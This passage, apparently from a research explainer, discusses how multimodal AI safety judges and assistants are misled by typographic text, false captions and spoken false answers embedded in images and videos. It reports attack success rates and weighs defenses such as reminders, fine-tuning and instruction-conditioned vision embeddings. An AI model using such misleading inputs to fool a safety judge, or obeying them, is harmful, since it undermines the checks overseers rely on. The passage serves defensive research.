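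This classifier generates no text, so a command can't make it write "aligned", but text that changes the attention pattern could still mislead it. The tests do cover a judge, but it handles only typed text, and Jia and colleagues leave agents that use images to future work. In a screenshot, a short command occupies a few patches among hundreds, so averaging might remove most of its signal.

### Does ignoring commands help against false evidence?

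Hierarchy training doesn't address false captions, which contain no instructions. Chen and Ghadiyaram used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to test whether other training helps against false statements. They added speech to WorldSense videos that stated a wrong answer but didn't tell the model to do anything. They tried a reminder to ignore instructions embedded in the video, and they fine-tuned the model on clips from AudioSet, a collection of labelled sounds. One version trained on clean clips and the other on clips with misleading speech, and both learned to give the original label.

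| Version | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | ASR over 1,585 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.71% | 24.10% | 60.57% |
| With the reminder | 49.27% | 24.98% | 58.80% |
| Fine-tuned on clean clips | 49.78% | 25.43% | 58.30% |
| Fine-tuned on attacked clips | 48.58% | 28.08% | 51.99% |

The reminder did almost nothing, as one would expect if the model treated the speech as information. Fine-tuning on attacked clips helped more, but it removed only about a fifth of the speech's effect. Without an attack, every version chose the attacker's answer on about 18% of questions. The speech added about 43 percentage points to that rate before training and about 34 after. Part of the improvement also appeared with clean clips, and accuracy on clean videos hardly changed.

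This test used a spoken attack on an assistant that had been trained to name sounds but then had to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Training on the same kind of question might have worked better. Even so, the contrast with WARD's perfect scores fits the idea that training works best when the attack has a recognisable form. A forged verdict is recognisable because it looks out of place on a web page, whereas a false caption can look exactly like a true one.

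Wallace and colleagues' method for misaligned instructions could in principle be extended to captions by training a judge to give the verdict it would give with the words removed. This is the right target for a violent picture with a reassuring caption, but it would fail for a hateful meme, just as masking does. The training examples would have to include both cases so that the judge learns when the words should count.

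RIO-Bench, published by Waseda and colleagues in 2025, tests this ability in general models. According to Chen and Ghadiyaram, it measures whether a model can use helpful text in a scene while ignoring misleading text. Testing both matters because a model that ignored all text would do perfectly on the misleading examples and fail the rest. The benchmark doesn't test safety verdicts, so a good score wouldn't show whether a judge can tell false reassurance from a caption that changes what a picture means.

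The operator could also choose what the image network extracts. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) trains an image network that takes a typed instruction along with the picture. When a picture showed one object with the name of another written across it, the instruction determined whether the vector represented the object or the word. An instruction to ignore the text made object recognition significantly more accurate under typographic attack. Such an instruction acts on both false labels and commands, and the operator can still ask for the text separately. This result is for an image network, not a judge. A judge would also need a rule for combining the object and text vectors when the picture looks harmless but the words change its meaning.
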